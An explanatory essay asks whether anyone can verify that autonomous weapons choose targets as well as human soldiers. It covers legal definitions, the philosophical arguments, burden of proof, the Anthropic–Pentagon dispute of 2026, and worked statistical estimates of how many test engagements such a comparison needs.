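# Can it be verified that autonomous weapons choose targets as well as humans?

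## What the objection says and what verifying parity would mean

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. That person may decide what kind of target it looks for, over what area and for how long, but does not choose the particular truck or soldier it hits. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), defines these weapons in much the same way. It covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human has set the target's parameters. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and fires.

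Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons rests on a prediction that they will attack too many of the wrong people. That objection should lapse if someone can show that the weapons choose targets at least as well as humans do.

The definition covers very different machines. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) describes a spectrum that runs from the antipersonnel mine, which a pressure sensor sets off, to a machine with human-level intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that shoots down missiles heading for a warship, is close to the mine. Britain's Brimstone missile has a mode in which the pilot releases it and it then finds a target inside a bounded field of fire. AI-guided drones are further along the spectrum, and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that they increasingly choose their own targets in Ukraine when Russian jamming cuts off the operator.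 Sparrow would exclude the Phalanx because he reserves the term for systems complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what they will attack, and why, even when they work perfectly. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that no one in the American debate can agree on what the term means. This disagreement matters because someone who claims a good record for "autonomous weapons" may be relying on decades of experience with ships' guns, which has little bearing on a drone hunting infantry in a town.

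In November 2026 the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two more years to develop an international instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (A News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). In its targeting doctrine, revised that April, the Pentagon accepts that US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". However, an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. By December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

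### Distinction and its two errors

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, requires an attacker to distinguish between combatants and civilians, and between military objectives and civilian objects. Only combatants and military objectives are lawful targets. Combatants stop being lawful targets when they surrender, or when wounds or unconsciousness put them out of the fight (*hors de combat*).

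An autonomous weapon can choose wrongly in two ways. It can attack a person or object that the law protects, which is a wrongful engagement, or it can spare a lawful target. Sparing a target breaks no law, but a tank that survives may go on to kill people. A typical recognition system gives each object in view a score, and the weapon attacks when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful engagements but causes the weapon to spare more lawful targets. A weapon that never fires makes no wrongful engagements, so a low rate of them means little without knowing how many lawful targets the weapon spared.

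Some of the difficulty is perception. Sparrow's example is a weapon that must use a moving sensor, in clutter and bad light, to tell a man with an assault rifle from a man with a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Other cases would be hard even with perfect sensors. In many war zones, men who take no part in the fighting carry rifles as a matter of honour. Children climb on decommissioned tanks in playgrounds. A gravely wounded soldier lying alone can look exactly like a soldier lying in ambush. People often get such cases right because they know how other people behave.

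### Arkin's claim and the objection

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin built his case on how often human soldiers get such decisions wrong. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* summarises his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, as arguing that robots should have to perform better than the average human soldier, but that moral perfection is too much to ask. His main evidence of soldiers' failings was a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's Surgeon General, in which soldiers admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and showed that they did not know what counts as a war crime.

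Arkin argued that a machine might do better because it feels no fear or anger, may have better sensors, and can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It also has no life to protect, so it can accept more risk while confirming a target. In his design, software blocks the weapon from firing unless the attack meets every programmed rule of law and engagement, and the weapon holds fire by default when the identification is in doubt. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies this to the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that American forces struck in October 2015. It argues that a drone of Arkin's kind would have carried the hospital's coordinates as a no-fire area and would not have attacked on its own. That is plausible, as long as somebody has loaded the right coordinates and the drone locates itself correctly.

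The survey supports only the half of the claim about soldiers. It shows that they behave worse than their armies would like to think, but it contains no evidence about machines. Soldiers' admissions of misconduct also do not give a rate of wrongful engagements per attack. The list of robots' advantages has a gap too, because a lack of anger should prevent killings that anger causes but will not help a robot tell a rifle from an umbrella.

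The performance objection concerns that gap. Critics hold that autonomous weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in reliably telling lawful from unlawful targets, a claim that *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes and disputes. Sparrow agrees with each side in part. He thinks the critics are right for the foreseeable future about insurgents or infantry in cities, but that machines might prove more reliable than people against tanks, aircraft, warships and submarines in a bounded area, where the targets have distinctive shapes and signatures and few civilians are present. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* replies to the critics that technical feasibility is an empirical question, which nobody can settle by reasoning alone. Arkin's prediction therefore needs evidence as much as theirs does. States already make the claim without evidence.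 At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that these weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce negative effects, but the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records no figures in support.

### Contingent and in-principle objections

A contingent objection would lapse if the facts changed, for instance if machines made fewer errors. Anthropic, an American AI developer, made such an objection in February 2026 during a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. The company said that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. The objection is contingent because it concerns the reliability of current systems, which Anthropic offered to help improve through research.

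An in-principle objection would stand however well the machine performed. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections of this kind because they thought the existing ones depended too much on the faults of current technology. They first argue that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if that judgment could be reduced to a list of rules. Many moral philosophers think this is impossible, because even a subtle rule gives the wrong answer in some cases when applied mechanically. On this argument, machines therefore cannot exercise moral judgment. They also argue that a just war requires those who kill to act for the right moral reasons, which a machine cannot do even when it hits the right target.

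Either argument may be mistaken. *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) challenges the premise about rules, because machine learning lets a system draw its own generalisations from examples. Purves and colleagues accept that they could be wrong, but say that if they are right, their claims "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity". An objection is in-principle because of what it would take to remove it, so its author can make it without being certain it is right.

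They also separate three kinds of mistake. A weapon makes an empirical mistake when it misreads the facts, a practical mistake when it carries out a sound decision badly, such as too late, and a moral mistake when the judgment behind the act is wrong. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. *Philosophical Disquisitions* illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a soldier of sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. A contingent objector who had seen proof of those two figures would have no further grounds to object. Purves and colleagues would still count the machine's lack of moral reasons against it, although they allow that a large enough advantage could outweigh that.

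Sparrow suggests that where innocent lives are at stake, the relevant standard may be perfection. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend this by saying that other soldiers kill three. If so, matching the human rate is not enough. Most of the public argument, including Arkin's, still uses human performance as the standard. Parity means a rate of wrongful engagements no higher than that of humans in the same role and conditions. Whether a contingent objection stays contingent if no one can ever verify parity is a separate question, as is who bears the burden of proof.

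### What a claim of parity has to fix

Nobody can check the claim that an autonomous weapon chooses targets as well as a human until whoever makes the claim specifies which errors count, what human error rate to compare against, which engagements the claim covers, how much confidence the evidence must give, and who does the checking.

The first choice is which error to count. Wrongful engagements are the natural choice, but counting them misses attacks on lawful targets that kill a disproportionate number of bystanders, which are also illegal. Counting civilian deaths would include those attacks and might reverse the result, since a weapon could make fewer wrongful attacks but kill more people in each. A lower error rate can also hide a larger number of errors. Sparrow notes that autonomy would let armies field more weapons. If an army halved its rate of wrongful engagements but made four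 times as many attacks, it would make twice as many wrongful engagements. Any measure requires ground truth, meaning the facts about who or what the weapon hit, and the weapon's own classification cannot supply those facts.

The human rate, call it *h*, is simply a number here. If *p* is the weapon's true rate, parity means that *p* ≤ *h*.

Both numbers depend on the engagements one looks at, as well as on the weapon or the soldier. Suppose a weapon attacks 95% of the tanks it meets and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks. Among 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it will hit about 95 tanks and one truck, so roughly 1% of its attacks are wrongful. On a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks, the same weapon will hit nine or ten tanks and about ten trucks, so about half of its attacks are wrongful. *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016) makes the point with a very crude weapon, the antipersonnel mine, which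 can be a legitimate defence for a fixed installation when it is laid in a marked field fenced off from civilians.

So a claim of parity needs an operating envelope, the stated places, times, targets and conditions for which an authority approves the system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a narrow one in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Even within an envelope, test results may not predict how a system performs in use. One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which troops use it. Another is edge cases, rare situations that tests are unlikely to contain and in which the system may fail,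 such as the tank in the playground.

A confidence level is needed because testers can't observe *p* directly and must infer it from a finite number of engagements. A short record without errors is weak evidence, since a weapon that gets one engagement in ten wrong will still complete ten trials without an error about 35% of the time. Requiring 95% confidence means, roughly, that a weapon worse than the human rate would pass no more than one time in twenty. It is also far harder to show that a weapon is no worse than a soldier than to establish that no one has shown it to be worse. A small test can support only the second claim while appearing to support the first. The experts' draft report, as the ICRC describes it, requires the weapon's targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable" but does not specify a number.

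Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to conduct a weapons review, which assesses whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons, and according to *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, only a small number have certified that they do so regularly. The essay still proposes basing regulation on Article 36. It accepts that states will keep certifying themselves and will not disclose their designs, so it proposes demonstrations in realistic test scenarios instead, noting that developers already like to show off videos of their systems. But videos selected by the developer provide very little evidence of a system's error rate.

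An outside checker would want the engagement log, which records what the weapon sensed, computed and did in an attack. They would also want an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. At present, outsiders often lack more basic facts. A News noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) that public information does not always establish how far a human took part in a given attack.

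With all five in place, a claim would be much more specific than "better than the average soldier". For example, inspectors who had the logs and independently established what the weapon hit might conclude with 95% confidence that, in attacks on armoured vehicles in a declared stretch of open desert, its share of wrongful engagements is no higher than *h*.

### Two meanings of verification

Performance verification means showing with adequate evidence that a weapon reaches a stated level of performance. Military lawyers also speak of target verification, the legal duty to check before an attack that the target is lawful. This duty applies to the particular target at the time of the attack, so an excellent average does not satisfy it. Conversely, a pilot's careful check of a target provides no evidence of how often the missile's own seeker goes wrong.

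With autonomous weapons, verifying targets depends partly on verifying the weapon's performance. A commander who releases a weapon over a road for six hours cannot look at each vehicle before the weapon strikes it, and a vehicle's status may change in the meantime. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The commander can still verify some things beforehand, such as the boundaries of the area and the absence of civilian traffic. But the weapon itself checks each target, and the commander's only basis for trusting that check is whatever verification of the weapon's performance someone has done.

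## The argument that an objection no one can discharge becomes permanent

A contingent objection should lapse once the right evidence comes in. If nobody can ever collect that evidence, the objector never has to give way, even if the machines are in fact better than people. The argument that the performance objection is in this position has four steps:

1. An army may use an autonomous weapon in a role only if it has adequate warrant, meaning good enough reason to believe, that the weapon does at least as well there as humans do.
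2. Adequate warrant needs evidence from representative engagements, meaning attacks that resemble the ones the weapon will make in use.
3. Standing features of war deny everyone that evidence. There are few chances to test, conditions change, the enemy works to make the weapon fail, and often nobody finds out for certain whom it hit.
4. So no one can ever discharge the objection, which is contingent in form but permanent in effect.

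This argument is a reconstruction. Different writers hold different steps, and none puts all four together. A campaigner for a ban could use it to argue that waiting until the machines are good enough means waiting forever, while a defender of the weapons could argue that a standard even a perfect machine could not meet is flawed.

The conclusion is still not an in-principle objection, because it would fail if an infallible witness testified that a weapon makes fewer wrongful engagements than soldiers do. And because the argument depends on what people can know, it rules out a weapon that would spare civilians just as it rules out one that would kill more of them.

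### Where the steps come from

Human Rights Watch (2016), which campaigns for a ban, comes closest to making the whole argument. It writes of "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" and adds that "it is not credible to assume a solution will be found". It reasons that programmers have to anticipate what a machine will meet, while war keeps producing situations that nobody anticipated. It therefore thinks it unwise to proceed on the assumption that these weapons will one day comply with the law.

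Most of this criticism is a prediction that autonomous weapons will choose targets badly. The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, an early critic of these weapons, makes the same prediction. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) quotes him as saying that "Humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot." Someone who shares his view should expect the weapons to fail a fair test. The permanence argument is addressed to people who doubt that anyone could run a fair test.

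In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) warn against relying on benchmarks because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". This is true, but it also applies to tests of bridges and soldiers. Their short paper illustrates the danger with invented scenarios rather than test results, so it does not show that tests miss more in autonomous weapons than they do in bridges or soldiers.

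The demand for warrant also comes, separately, from writing on precaution. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) borrow the Precaution Thesis from the philosopher James Lenman. Under this thesis, anyone who imposes a risk on other people must take all reasonable precautions against harming them, and must do so in a way justifiable to each of them individually.

### Who has to show what

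The side with the burden of proof loses while the evidence is missing. That loss is usually temporary, but it becomes permanent if the evidence can never be obtained, so it matters a great deal which side has the burden.

Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, opposes a ban but thinks his own side must show that the weapons comply with the laws of war. He argues that those laws already balance military need against humanitarian concern, so a state cannot cite military need again to exempt a weapon from them. He wants each design tested in conditions that realistically reproduce both the environment and the way troops will use it, and deployed only if it passes. He suspects that many designs that rely on machine learning will fail, and that for a while all of them may. When that happens, he expects manufacturers and militaries to press for a lower standard, and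 he thinks that keeping the standard high may be the most important job for ethicists in this field.

Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, similarly reads international law as requiring states to demonstrate compliance before they deploy a weapon, which makes lethal autonomous weapons illegal at least until someone has done adequate research and testing. But he is writing about the rule against unnecessary suffering, and he regards mistaken targeting as a technical issue that progress may well fix.

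Zając thinks the burden of proof is very light for anyone disputing the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply, because one counterexample defeats it. His is a fighter drone in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Step 4, that no one can ever verify parity in any role, is equally sweeping, so a single role in which someone can verify parity would refute it. The permanence argument can hold only for roles where wartime conditions prevent anyone from gathering the evidence, such as attacks on infantry in towns.

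Human Rights Watch answers narrow examples of this sort by pointing to cluster munitions. Defenders of these weapons used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, but armies then used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is a good reason to distrust promises of limited use, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can verify how a weapon performs within those limits.

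Heller accepts the demand for warrant in step 1 but disputes the claim that machines will never comply with the law as well as human soldiers. Before a weapon is fielded, he too requires people to make sure that it can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could, a process he calls "meaningful human certification", after M.L. Cummings. He does put the burden of proving the "never" claim on critics, but there he is answering people who want a permanent prohibition.

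### How safe the weapon has to be

If the standard were perfection, as Sparrow suggests it might be, the objection would be permanent simply because no weapon is perfect. Simpson and Müller reject that standard. They propose a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that an engineered system must reach, given what it costs to build, what it is worth, what harm its failures would do and who would bear that harm. A bridge, for example, might be designed to withstand temperatures from −20 to 50°C and trucks of up to five tons for a hundred years. If a flood of a size expected once in 300 years destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted resources.

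They set two conditions for autonomous weapons. The enemy country's non-combatants must face a lower risk of unjust death when the force fighting there includes autonomous weapons than when it is all human, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. It need not be zero, so a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every hundred combatants could be permissible.

An obvious objection is that an army that sends machines shifts risk from its own soldiers to foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer it with arithmetic, part of which comes from Lenman. In their example, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11 by cutting the risk to almost nothing for 19 million people while raising it fivefold for the remaining million. Most people think this is unfair to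 the million, although fewer people die. A third policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million. That leaves 10 deaths, and everybody is safer than before, though not equally. Autonomous weapons would resemble this third policy if *r₂* is below *r₁*, because the army's own soldiers would avoid the risk and the enemy's civilians would face less of it than they otherwise would.

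This condition can be harder to meet than parity because it concerns the risk from all of a force's operations. An army that passes a test of parity can still fail to meet the condition if it attacks more often.

The tolerance level fixes how low the risk must be, but not how confident anyone must be that it is that low. The permanence argument is about that confidence. Simpson and Müller want governments to license these weapons only after thorough testing and inspection, but they don't specify how much confidence is required. They call the question of whether *r₂* will be lower than *r₁* deep and difficult, and note that Arkin expects it to be lower and Sharkey does not.

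### Recruits and ordinary bombs

Armies don't prove that a soldier's rate of wrongful engagements will stay below some figure before they arm him, and nobody certifies that an ordinary bomb is as discriminating as a careful human. If step 1 asks more of autonomous weapons than of anything else in the arsenal, their defenders can call it a double standard. Zając argues that objections to these weapons must use criteria that apply to all other weapons too. He is discussing objections from outside the laws of war, but he regards compliance with those laws as the model of such a criterion.

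The comparison with bombs is of little use because the crew chooses an unguided bomb's target. Testers need to know how far from the aiming point the bomb tends to land. They can measure that distance on a range, and it does not depend on whether the people below are soldiers.

Recruits are a better comparison, because they do choose. Heller cites a 1993 experiment in which Perrin, Barnett and Walrath tested the judgement of anti-air warfare officers. The officers neglected base rates, ignored how reliable their sources were, and recalled more of the information that supported their conclusion. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Armies rely on training and experience even though these appear to be rather weak evidence of good judgement.

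Armies start out knowing far more about recruits than about new software. They have long experience of how people see, panic and obey, and a soldier can explain afterwards what he thought he saw. A targeting model may fail because of a change in the scene that no person would notice. An army may therefore need to test the machine much more to be equally confident in both, and doing so is not a double standard. Simpson and Müller observe that regulators license drugs by type but large bridges one at a time. Autonomous weapons are like drugs in this respect, because many units run the same software. Testing one unit is therefore informative about the others, which is not true of testing one recruit, but the units also share any fault in the software.

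The symmetry reply does weaken the comparison itself. Step 1 refers to the human error rate, *h*, and the conditions that hide a machine's error rate also hide *h*. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan alone, but neither gives a rate per attack. If nobody can measure either rate, critics do not know that humans do better, and have only a presumption in favour of existing practice. That presumption may be reasonable. Simpson and Müller, who oppose a ban, point out that people find it easier to forgo a new advantage than to give up one they already rely on, which is a reason to be careful before the weapons arrive. But critics still need to defend the presumption on grounds other than the lack of evidence about machines.

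### Proof and reasonable warrant

The word "warrant" can refer to two different standards. The stricter one is proof, which would be a statistical demonstration, from a fair sample of attacks, that the weapons choose targets as well as humans do. A war may not supply enough attacks for such a demonstration. The weaker standard is reasonable warrant, which means having grounds, from any relevant source, that are good enough to act on given what is at stake.

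The permanence argument must use the same standard throughout, whether proof or reasonable grounds for trust, and it has difficulty with both. If step 1 requires proof, it is too strict, since armies field almost nothing else on that basis. If it requires only reasonable grounds, step 2 becomes doubtful, because people often have good reason to trust something they have never seen succeed in representative conditions.

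Engineers, for example, establish that a bridge design will last a hundred years by knowing and testing the materials, employing competent builders and submitting to an inspector, not by building a few dozen bridges and waiting. Simpson and Müller contrast this with mefloquine, an antimalarial drug that makes some people hallucinate. If the acceptable limit is 1 patient in 1,000, one man's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is within it. We can tell only from the figures for everyone who has taken it.

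Autonomous weapons fall at different points between the bridge and the drug. A seeker that looks for the heat and shape of a tank is partway towards the bridge, since engineers can partly explain what it responds to and what would fool it. A neural network that classifies people's behaviour as hostile is much closer to the drug. Colijn and Podar describe such systems as black boxes, whose operators have little idea how they reach a decision. The less anyone understands about why a system works, the more the case for trusting it depends on counting results, and the stronger step 2 becomes. The demand for representative engagements is therefore most convincing for the weapons that people worry about most.

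Settling for reasonable warrant has a danger of its own, which is that almost any encouraging number can start to look like enough.

### Whether it is only a matter of time

Heller thinks it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. He expects sensors and recognition software to keep improving, while decades of psychology research suggest that people under fire will keep misjudging. He also argues that applying the law requires less insight into other minds than critics suppose. A uniform makes a soldier a lawful target whatever he is thinking. Surrender consists of a few recognised acts, such as raising one's hands, waving a white flag or, for an aircrew, waggling the wings. A civilian who fires at troops or carries ammunition to the front line loses protection because of what he does.

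If that is right, it helps with verification as well as performance, because testers can stage hundreds of people raising their hands in different light, weather and clothing but cannot stage an intention. According to Heller, Sparrow disagrees because the signs of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit, so reading them still means recognising an intention. Heller concedes that intention still matters in some cases where civilians join the fighting.

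He makes a more awkward concession about perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender in order to attack. He says that there is "no obvious way to compare" how well humans and machines detect it, and concludes that we have no reason to expect a significant difference. But without a way to compare them, nobody can show that the machine is as good. On this one task, he has conceded the premise that the permanence argument needs, and then assumed that machines do as well as humans unless shown otherwise.

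Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, call the belief that machines will outperform humans "an article of faith". They found that Heller's evidence that machines recognise objects as well as people do is a system from Malong Technologies, a Chinese company, which sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. His evidence that machines can tell real guns from fake ones is a figure of nearly 95% from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. Even if the 94.78% figure is accurate, the system misclassified about one photograph in nineteen, and the photographs did not show people trying to hide.

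Colijn and Podar also list problems that computer vision has with recognising human action, including bad weather, poor image quality, changes of viewpoint and a shortage of violent footage to train on. Violent acts can look very different from one another and quite like harmless ones. One of the surveys behind this list dates from 2020, and computer vision has advanced since then. Colijn and Podar's concern about distribution shift is less dated. They quote the researcher Paddy Walker, who warns that even slightly unfamiliar data can confound a weapon's learned behaviour, particularly where much of the scene is hidden or camouflaged. They add that conditions change during a war, for instance when an army adopts new uniforms, so a system that passed its tests can get worse even if no one alters it.

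On the evidence, Schwarz and Renic have the stronger case, because Heller is writing about war but his figures come from shops. They expect more data and better hardware to ease some of the problems, but say that others may remain. They call it an open question whether machines will ever be good enough, which counts equally against "never" and "only a matter of time". They also object that it makes no sense to judge machines and humans by the same standard of effectiveness, an objection that would hold however good machines became. If they are right, parity was never the right test and nobody needs to verify it. But that is an objection in principle, so it does not need the permanence argument.

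Heller's prediction about what machines will be able to do could also come true without refuting step 3, which concerns what anyone will be able to show about them.

The difficulty of sampling a future war supports step 3 better than the common argument that a weapon could face too many situations to test. Human Rights Watch makes the common argument when it speaks of an infinite number of contingencies that no programmer could account for in advance. But a tester does not need every possible street, just as a pollster does not need to interview every voter, so long as the streets in the test are a fair sample of those the weapon will meet. No one can draw a fair sample from a war that has not happened yet, against an enemy who will have studied the weapon by then.

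### The circle of evidence and use

A weapon's engagements in war are the best evidence of how it performs there. But an army may not use the weapon in war until it has evidence to justify doing so, and it can get that evidence only by using it there.

Heller's certification has this problem. He wants people to judge at leisure, before a mission, whether a weapon that has already been used was reliable enough to send out again, among other things. That is sensible for a second mission, but somebody still has to authorise the first. Simpson and Müller's case for putting civilians at risk without their consent has a similar problem. The civilians have no good complaint if the weapon lowers their risk, but no one knows whether it does before the first deployment, so the army would be justifying an experiment by the result it hopes to get.

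People often break circles like this. Simpson and Müller mention learner drivers, who need to drive on the road in order to become competent. Letting them drive alone would be negligent, so someone guides them until they pass a test. The military equivalent is a system that picks out targets in a real war while a person decides whether to fire. This produces evidence of how well the system identifies targets under those conditions before any weapon attacks by itself.

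The person has to be an independent check on the machine. Schwarz and Renic cite a Bloomberg report that operators of Project Maven, an American system that nominates targets, could sign off as many as 80 in an hour, in a "rapid staccato" of acceptances. Heller reviews research finding that people tend to trust a computer's recommendations uncritically, that neither expertise nor warnings prevent this, and that the problem gets worse as the machine becomes more accurate. Ten thousand approved targets might therefore show only that operators seldom disagree with the software. To learn how often the software was right, someone would have to establish what each target was, preferably before seeing the machine's classification.

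A cautious army could also study the record of a less cautious one that has already used a similar weapon. But that record exists only because the other army did not wait for such evidence before using its weapon.

The circle is inescapable only if evidence must justify either full use or none. If modest evidence can justify a modest use, and that use yields better evidence, an army can expand both in stages. Each stage still extends use to conditions that the evidence does not quite cover. For fighting in cities the gap may be too large, but that would have to be shown separately for each role the weapons are given.

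### What would count as an answer

A ban, like war, could leave the objection unanswered indefinitely. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits developing, producing and using these weapons. Such a treaty would also stop the tests that might one day answer the performance objection. Zając complains that most prohibitionists claim to know how those tests would come out from the concept of an autonomous weapon alone. Human Rights Watch's position is consistent, because some of its reasons for a ban, including accountability and human dignity, do not depend on performance. But under its treaty, the objection about errors would be permanent because states had decided to stop testing.

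Anthropic told the Pentagon in early 2026 that its models were not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company's head, Dario Amodei, said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had not accepted the company's offer of joint research. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to agree to "any lawful use" and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, responded by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted personal control of the US military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). These accusations have no bearing on how often the models make mistakes. By 5 March the government had imposed penalties and Anthropic was planning to challenge them in court, according to TechCentral.ie's *Claude developer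 draws the line at autonomous weapons, mass surveillance* (2026).

A contingent objector ought to offer research, as Amodei did, since it could produce the evidence that would remove the objection. He compares the models with the critical judgement of "highly trained, professional troops", which is a higher standard than Arkin's average soldier, and says that the weapons would need guardrails that do not exist yet. But he does not say what error rate would be low enough to remove the objection or what test would measure it. If the Pentagon had accepted the offer, the two sides would have had to agree on both before either could say that the objection had lapsed.

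## How many engagements a statistical comparison needs

Even if Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed on an error rate and a kind of test, they would still have to decide how many attacks the test should include. Probability theory gives a number between a few dozen and tens of thousands, assuming that the test attacks are a fair sample of real ones, that each is independent of the others, and that nobody alters the weapon during the test. The number rises steeply when those assumptions fail.

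### A record without errors

The simplest case is a weapon that has made no wrongful engagements so far. If its true rate is *p*, each attack has a 1 − *p* chance of being free of error, and *n* independent attacks have a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of all being so. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has lost none of the first 30 patients can conclude only that a new operation's death rate is probably below about 10%, even if the operation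 feels safe.

To show that a weapon's error rate is below 1%, testers need 299 attacks without an error. If they allow one error, they need 473 attacks, and if they allow two, they need 628. They must choose one of these plans before they start, because switching to a longer one after an error gives a weapon with too high an error rate a second chance to pass.

The length of the clean record also depends heavily on the confidence level. It must be 459 attacks at 99% confidence but only 69 at 50%. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of driverless cars for the American research institute RAND, mentions that carmakers sometimes use 50% for vehicle components. That would be a strange standard for a weapon, since one that was slightly too dangerous would pass about half the time.

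A test that allows no errors also often fails good weapons. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attacks without an error. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about one time in four. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a weapon is bad, and testers who want good weapons to pass need a longer test that allows some errors.

### Comparing the weapon with soldiers

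A limit of 1% is only useful for judging parity if humans manage about 1%. If nobody knows the human rate, testers have to measure it by having soldiers and the weapon each carry out *n* engagements in the same role. The standard formula for the size of each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Here *p₁* is the soldiers' true rate and *p₂* the weapon's. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two results. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of engagements needed. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means the test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

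If soldiers attack wrongly 2% of the time and the weapon 1%, the sum in brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295. Dividing by the square of the gap, 0.01², gives 295, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 2,300 engagements in each group. If the rates are 1% and 0.8%, the sum is 0.017836 and the gap is 0.002, so each group needs about 35,000 engagements. In a test of that size, the soldiers would make about 350 wrongful attacks and the weapon about 280.

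If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. No test, however long, can show that a weapon exactly as good as soldiers is better than they are. Parity only requires showing that the weapon is no worse, and this needs a margin, the amount by which it could be worse and still be acceptable. Kalra and Paddock mention this approach, called a non-inferiority test, as an option for cars. If both true rates are 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, testers need about 4,900 engagements in each group. With a margin of 0.2 points, they need more than 30,000. Someone has to defend the margin to the people at risk, since half a point could mean five more wrongful attacks in every thousand engagements.

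The test needs far fewer attacks if the human rate is treated as already known. Kalra and Paddock do this for drivers, and their formula gives about 620 attacks, all by the weapon, for a known human rate of 2% and a weapon rate of 1%. Part of the reduction comes from testing only whether the weapon is better, not whether it is worse. They warn that this assumption of a known rate is too generous even for driving. Drivers under-report crashes, and the human rate is not fixed: American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Armies know far less about soldiers' targeting errors than is known about drivers' crashes.

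Testers can also save effort by showing soldiers and the weapon the same scenes. This helps when both tend to make mistakes on the same scenes, but saves nothing if their mistakes are unrelated. In the best case, the soldiers make every mistake the weapon makes, plus an equal number of others. About 780 scenes would then be enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate.

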